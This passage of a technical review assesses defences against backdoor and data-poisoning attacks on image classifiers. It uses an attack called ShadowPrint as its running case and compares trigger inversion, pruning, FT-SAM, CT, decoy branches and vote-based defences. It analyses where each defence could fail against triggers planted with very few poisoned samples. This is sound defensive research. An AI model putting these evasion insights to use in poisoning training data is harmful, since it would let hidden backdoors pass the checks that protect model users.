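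If one class needs an unusually small shift, the defender treats it as the target, because training on poisoned samples should have moved that class's boundary towards the clean images. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give each image its correct label even when the shift is added to the image's embedding. Iwahana and colleagues found that the computed shift correlated strongly with the trigger's real effect on a CIFAR-10 model. They report that their method removes backdoors better than existing methods on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs.

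The method assumes that a trigger too faint to notice changes the embedding only slightly. That doesn't follow, because adversarial perturbations are also faint and can completely change a network's output. ShadowPrint's attacker even benefits from a large change to the embedding, provided it is the same for all images.

A simple two-class model shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose that, before poisoning, all clean images lie at distance $d$ from the target class's boundary. The trigger moves every embedding a distance $r$ in a direction that plays no part in ordinary classification. Training on the poisoned samples then tilts the boundary just enough to put the triggered images on the target's side. The smallest shift that moves the clean images into the target class is now

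$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+(d/r)^2}}$$

If the trigger moves embeddings by half of $d$, the computed shift is 55% smaller than before poisoning, and the target class should stand out. If the trigger moves them by five times $d$, the shift is only 2% smaller and would point mostly towards the target's ordinary features, with a cosine of about 0.2 to the trigger's direction. Real training usually tilts the boundary further than the minimum, which would help the defender. Even so, a trigger that moves embeddings a long way before any poisoning may be harder to detect with this method than a weaker one.

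### Suppressing a class's own features

Many detectors compute a statistic for every class, such as how confidently the model can be made to predict it, and flag the model if one class is an outlier. But a class with very distinctive features can also be an outlier, or can score as highly as the real target and so hide it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this by steering the detector's search away from a class's own features.

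They explain the idea with a linear classifier in which each class's weight vector is a weighted sum of that class's training examples. The target class's weight vector also contains $\alpha b$, where $b$ is now a triggered example from another class and $\alpha$ is its weight. For each class $k$, the defender searches for the unit-length input $y$ with the highest score $w_k\cdot y$ among inputs orthogonal to all of that class's clean examples. If the class is unpoisoned, this score is zero. For the target class, the part of $\alpha b$ orthogonal to the clean examples remains, so the score is positive.

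Deep networks don't satisfy these conditions exactly. Yang and colleagues therefore use ten clean images per class to learn which features matter for that class, and add a penalty when the search moves towards those features. They added the penalty to several existing detectors, including MMBD, which looks for an input with the largest possible gap between one class's score and the next highest. On CIFAR-10 backdoors with one source class and one target class, the penalty raised MMBD's detection rate from 66% to 96% for BadNets and from 68% to 100% for a trigger that alters one pixel. The share of clean models it correctly cleared rose from 86% to 96%. Against WaNet, detection rose only from 0% to 20%.

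ShadowPrint looks like a good candidate for this approach because its loss ignores the target class. FFCBA and Narcissus should be harder to detect this way because their triggers imitate that class. Yang and colleagues tested a crude version of such an attack by choosing "dog" as the target class and blending pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. The improved MMBD still detected at least 90% of the backdoors, even when the face was clearly visible.

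The two-class model suggests a limit here too. The further the trigger moves embeddings by itself, the less weight it needs to receive during training, and so the smaller the target class's remaining score. Any positive score is enough in the linear theory because the other classes score zero, but in real networks their scores aren't zero and could exceed a small target score.

### Evidence from the weights

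Xu and Koffas argue that attackers have neglected a network's parameters. Every backdoor ends up in the trained weights, yet researchers rarely test attacks against defences that examine those weights. Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including input detectors, tests for whether a model has a backdoor, and methods for repairing models.

To find where a backdoor lies, researchers added the trigger to clean images and measured how much each channel's output changed. In the layer before the final classifier, some of the 512 channels changed far more than any did in an unpoisoned model. They then tried removing the most affected channels for ten of the attacks. In every case, some cutoff removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy on clean images high. This test requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have, so practical methods have to find the channels another way.

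In adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the defender searches for small changes to the neurons' weights that do the most damage. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to activate the backdoor without a trigger. The defender then removes the neurons most sensitive to them.

In CLP, or channel Lipschitzness pruning, the defender needs no images at all. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

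$$|f(a)-f(a')| \leq L\,\lVert a-a'\rVert \quad\text{for all } a, a'$$

A channel's Lipschitz constant limits how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. For example, a channel that computes $3a_1+4a_2$ has a constant of 5. A faint trigger depends on channels that amplify small changes, so the defender estimates each channel's constant from its weights and removes the channels with unusually high values.

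The table shows how often six of the attacks still succeeded after a repair. FT-SAM, one of the repairs used against Eminence, adjusts neurons with unusually large weights. Adap-blend is Qi and colleagues' variant of Blended. AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | ANP | CLP | FT-SAM | FST | BTI-DBF(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
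| WaNet | 99.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Adap-blend | 99.7% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 22.4% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 28.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 24.0% | 54.2% | 98.1% |

Of the 12 attacks, ANP reduced the success rates of eight to below 10%, and CLP did the same for nine. FT-SAM reduced all 12 to 24% or less, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points in most cases.

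The distinction between feature space and parameter space is partly a matter of wording, though. Xu and Koffas located the backdoor by measuring changes in activations, the same kind of changes that Iwahana and colleagues try to reconstruct. A repair guided by features still has to change weights, and unusual weights in a channel matter because of their effect on features. The practical question is which evidence best identifies the weights to change when the trigger is unknown.

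Xu and Koffas also showed that an attacker who controls training, as ShadowPrint's doesn't, can make the backdoor less conspicuous in the weights.

### The attacks most like ShadowPrint

None of the 12 attacks has a trigger optimised on a surrogate's embeddings. The closest are AdvDoor and Narcissus, in which the attacker optimises a pattern on a surrogate's predictions, and Blended, which applies its trigger with the same formula as ShadowPrint.

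The feature-guided repairs did badly only against these three attacks and DFBA, in which the attacker edits a model's weights directly. FST and BTI-DBF(U) left the success rates of Blended and AdvDoor at nearly 100%, and BTI-DBF(U) barely affected Narcissus. FT-SAM reduced all three to between 1% and 24%. If ShadowPrint behaves like these related attacks, a defender who followed Feng and colleagues' advice would have chosen the weaker repairs. Future feature-guided methods might do better, but the advice needs evidence that they would.

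Weight-based repair worked less well on a larger dataset. Xu and Koffas tested eight of the attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a different network and only three repairs. AdvDoor still succeeded 98.9% of the time after FT-SAM, 100% after CLP and 61.3% after I-BAU. Narcissus succeeded more than 83% of the time after either FT-SAM or CLP. Xu and Koffas's finding that every attack failed against at least one repair therefore applies to CIFAR-10.

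On the ImageNet subset, FT-SAM reduced the success rate of BadNets to 2.2% and of Blended to 0.4%, so its failure against AdvDoor wasn't simply due to weakness. Either AdvDoor's backdoor was stored in a way that FT-SAM couldn't remove, or the perturbation misled the network without a backdoor. The second explanation is unlikely on CIFAR-10, where the same kind of trigger succeeded only 1.2% of the time after FT-SAM. Testing the trigger on a model trained on the ImageNet subset without poisoned data would show which explanation is right there.

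### Eminence's survival of FT-SAM

Eminence's attack success rate reportedly stayed above 85% after FT-SAM. None of the 12 attacks stayed that high on CIFAR-10, so Eminence would be a striking exception, but the claim is plausible. According to Xu and Koffas, FT-SAM works because attacks usually create neurons with large weights to guarantee a high success rate. If Eminence's trigger already moves embeddings a long way, five poisoned samples may be able to redirect them without creating such neurons.

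AdvDoor's result on the ImageNet subset shows that a trigger optimised on a surrogate can survive FT-SAM while ordinary backdoors don't. But it does not rule out that Eminence's trigger could survive without a backdoor. Applying Xu and Koffas's measurement to an Eminence model and an unpoisoned one would help test this. If the trigger changed the same channels by about the same amount in both, any repair would have little to remove.

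Their results are inconclusive because they used a poison rate of 5% for the comparison, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, which is 500 times as many as in ShadowPrint's smallest attack. With so many poisoned samples, training has far more opportunity to build conspicuous neurons. The result for Blended in the table therefore doesn't show that ANP or CLP would work against a similar pattern learned from five images.

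### Detection at low poison rates

Yang and colleagues chose the lowest poison rates at which each attack worked well. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1%, or 50 images. UNICORN, a trigger-inversion method related to FeatureRE, identified the backdoor and its target class in 54% of trials, compared with 95% in its original paper at a poison rate of 5%. BTI-DBF's success rate fell from 100% to 72%.

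The comparison combines results from different papers, so the poison rate may not explain the whole difference. At the threshold Yang and colleagues used to get the 72%, BTI-DBF also flagged every clean model. With a stricter threshold, it cleared 40% of clean models but detected only 12% of the BadNets backdoors.

Some detectors still work when the poisoning rate is low. Neural Cleanse found 90% of the same BadNets backdoors, and MMBD found 82%. Five of the ten detectors compared did better against BadNets at 0.1% poisoning than against WaNet at 5%, so the type of trigger can matter more than the number of poisoned samples.

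Another example is CT, a defence that Xu and Koffas tested. The defender trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean images that have random labels. The random labels destroy the usual connection between a bird's features and the label "bird", but not the connection between a trigger and its target. An image is therefore suspicious if the network still gives it the label it has in the training set. For BadNets, CT found every poisoned image at all five poisoning rates tested, the lowest of which was 150 images. At that lowest rate, it also flagged 222 of the 49,850 clean images. Against a patch-based attack designed to avoid separation in feature space, it found only 86 of 150 poisoned images.

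CT might work well against ShadowPrint because an aligned trigger should be easy to connect with a label. But 150 images is 30 times ShadowPrint's lowest count, and the connection would have to survive training on many random labels. So we can't tell from the lowest rates used by Yang and colleagues and by Xu and Koffas what happens with five images.

### A decoy for the backdoor

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, try to stop the main network from learning the backdoor. They add a small branch that runs from the input to the final classifier alongside the main network, train both on the suspect data, and then delete the branch. Backdoors are usually easier to learn than ordinary classes because every poisoned image has the same trigger, so the branch should learn the backdoor first.

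The main network would eventually learn the backdoor too, so the defence adds training losses that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions. It also weights the branches' predictions for each image by how uncertain each branch is, so that the main network can learn ordinary images that the small branch learned early.

With 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, five attacks had an average success rate of 0.48% after the small branch was removed. Accuracy on clean images was about 89% to 90%. Without the extra losses, the average success rate was 90.79%, so adding and removing a branch isn't enough on its own.

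The defence's theory depends on poisoned samples reinforcing one another, so that $N$ of them in a batch have roughly $N$ times the effect of one on training. Zhu and colleagues use batches of 128 images, so a 10% poison rate gives about 13 poisoned images per batch. With five poisoned images in 50,000, only about one batch in 78 contains any. Zhu and colleagues leave out the extra losses in the first pass through the data so that each branch can begin learning its own part, but that pass would include only five poisoned images. The small branch might still learn the trigger if it is unusually easy.

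They report that the defence holds at different poison rates. In their tests on the full ImageNet dataset, the lower rate was 1%, a hundred times ShadowPrint's. Two of the three transformers they fine-tuned at that rate didn't acquire a working backdoor even without a defence, so only the third could test the defence. In that model, it reduced attack success from 97.0% to 1.3%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who used a surrogate model to optimise triggers to be hard for the small branch to learn. The defence reduced this attack's success rate to 0.01%, which they attribute to the triggers transferring poorly to a newly trained network. ShadowPrint's triggers transfer well even between different architectures, so this result is weaker evidence that the defence would stop ShadowPrint. But ShadowPrint's attacker doesn't try to make the trigger hard to learn, so the small branch might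 capture it anyway.

### Every defence needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no defence can detect backdoors in general. In one of their examples, an attacker pastes realistic hats onto pictures of cats and keeps the label "cat". A classifier trained on these pictures tends to label other animals as cats when they wear hats. Cats in an honest dataset might wear hats too, so only the attacker's intention distinguishes this trigger from a natural feature. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", although nobody has altered the training data.

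A defender therefore has to assume something about the backdoor or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues describe four kinds of assumption in earlier defences:

| What the defender assumes | How the assumption can fail | Does it fit ShadowPrint? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in feature space | The attacker designs the poisoned samples to avoid separation | Unknown, because nobody has reported the embeddings in a victim's network |
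| The trigger has a particular structure, such as a small size | The attacker uses a different kind of trigger | Not if the defender expects a small patch |
| Poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean images | The attacker uses correctly labelled images, which can help | Doubtful for the clean-label version |
| Common features in the clean data are enough for good accuracy | Accurate classification also depends on rare features | This depends on the clean data, not on the trigger |

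Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on examples with some feature, measured as how strongly it favours their training labels, when $k$ other training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A successful backdoor should have a low $g(0)$, because an unpoisoned model shouldn't respond to the trigger, and a high $g(p)$ after the attacker adds $p$ poisoned samples. The strength must therefore be large somewhere between 0 and $p$. Weakening the trigger to escape detection would also make the attack less effective.

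To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack on random parts of CIFAR-10, usually half of the data. They then looked for groups of training examples that strongly reinforced one another, removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the data, and trained a new model. In all eight experiments, the new model classified between 83% and 85% of triggered images correctly, almost the same as for clean images. Spectral signatures left accuracy on triggered images below 35% in three of the experiments.

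### Which assumption is hard to break

ShadowPrint should look very strong by this measure, because five poisoned samples have to change the model's output completely. The smallest attack in the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues used 750, so the average effect of a ShadowPrint sample could be 150 times as large for the same overall change. A low poison count hides an attack from class-wide statistics but makes each poisoned sample more influential.

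The method might still miss them. If one or two poisoned samples are enough to create the backdoor, adding a third has no further effect. Khaddaj and colleagues had a similar problem with 2,500 poisoned samples, because half the data already contained so many that adding more made no difference. They solved it by training on only 30% of the data. With five poisoned samples, about one in 32 random halves of the data would contain none, so roughly 3,000 of 100,000 models would be unpoisoned and could be compared with the rest. But many harmless groups of five images, such as photographs of the same rare dog breed, also have strong effects on one another, and the trigger would have to stand out among these.

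The assumption that $g(0)$ is low is the more fundamental problem. If an aligned trigger already makes an unpoisoned model assign most images to the target class, the poisoned samples add little and won't look influential. If the trigger moves them to another class instead, $g(0)$ is low for the target and the method could work. Defenders can therefore also use the zero-poison control to decide whether to look for influential training samples at all.

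The defender could instead assume that the number of poisoned samples is small. Levine and Feizi built a defence on this assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues cite it as an example of the approach that relies on common features. It divides the training data among many models, which vote on each input. If each image goes to only one model, five poisoned images can affect at most five votes. They can't change the result if the winning class would otherwise lead by more than ten votes.

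The voting defence turns ShadowPrint's main advantage into a weakness. The attacker can add more poisoned samples to overcome the vote, but that makes them easier for statistical filters to find. The defence reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Its guarantee covers only the effect of the poisoned samples. If the trigger makes unpoisoned models misclassify inputs, the attack could win the vote without any poisoned samples.
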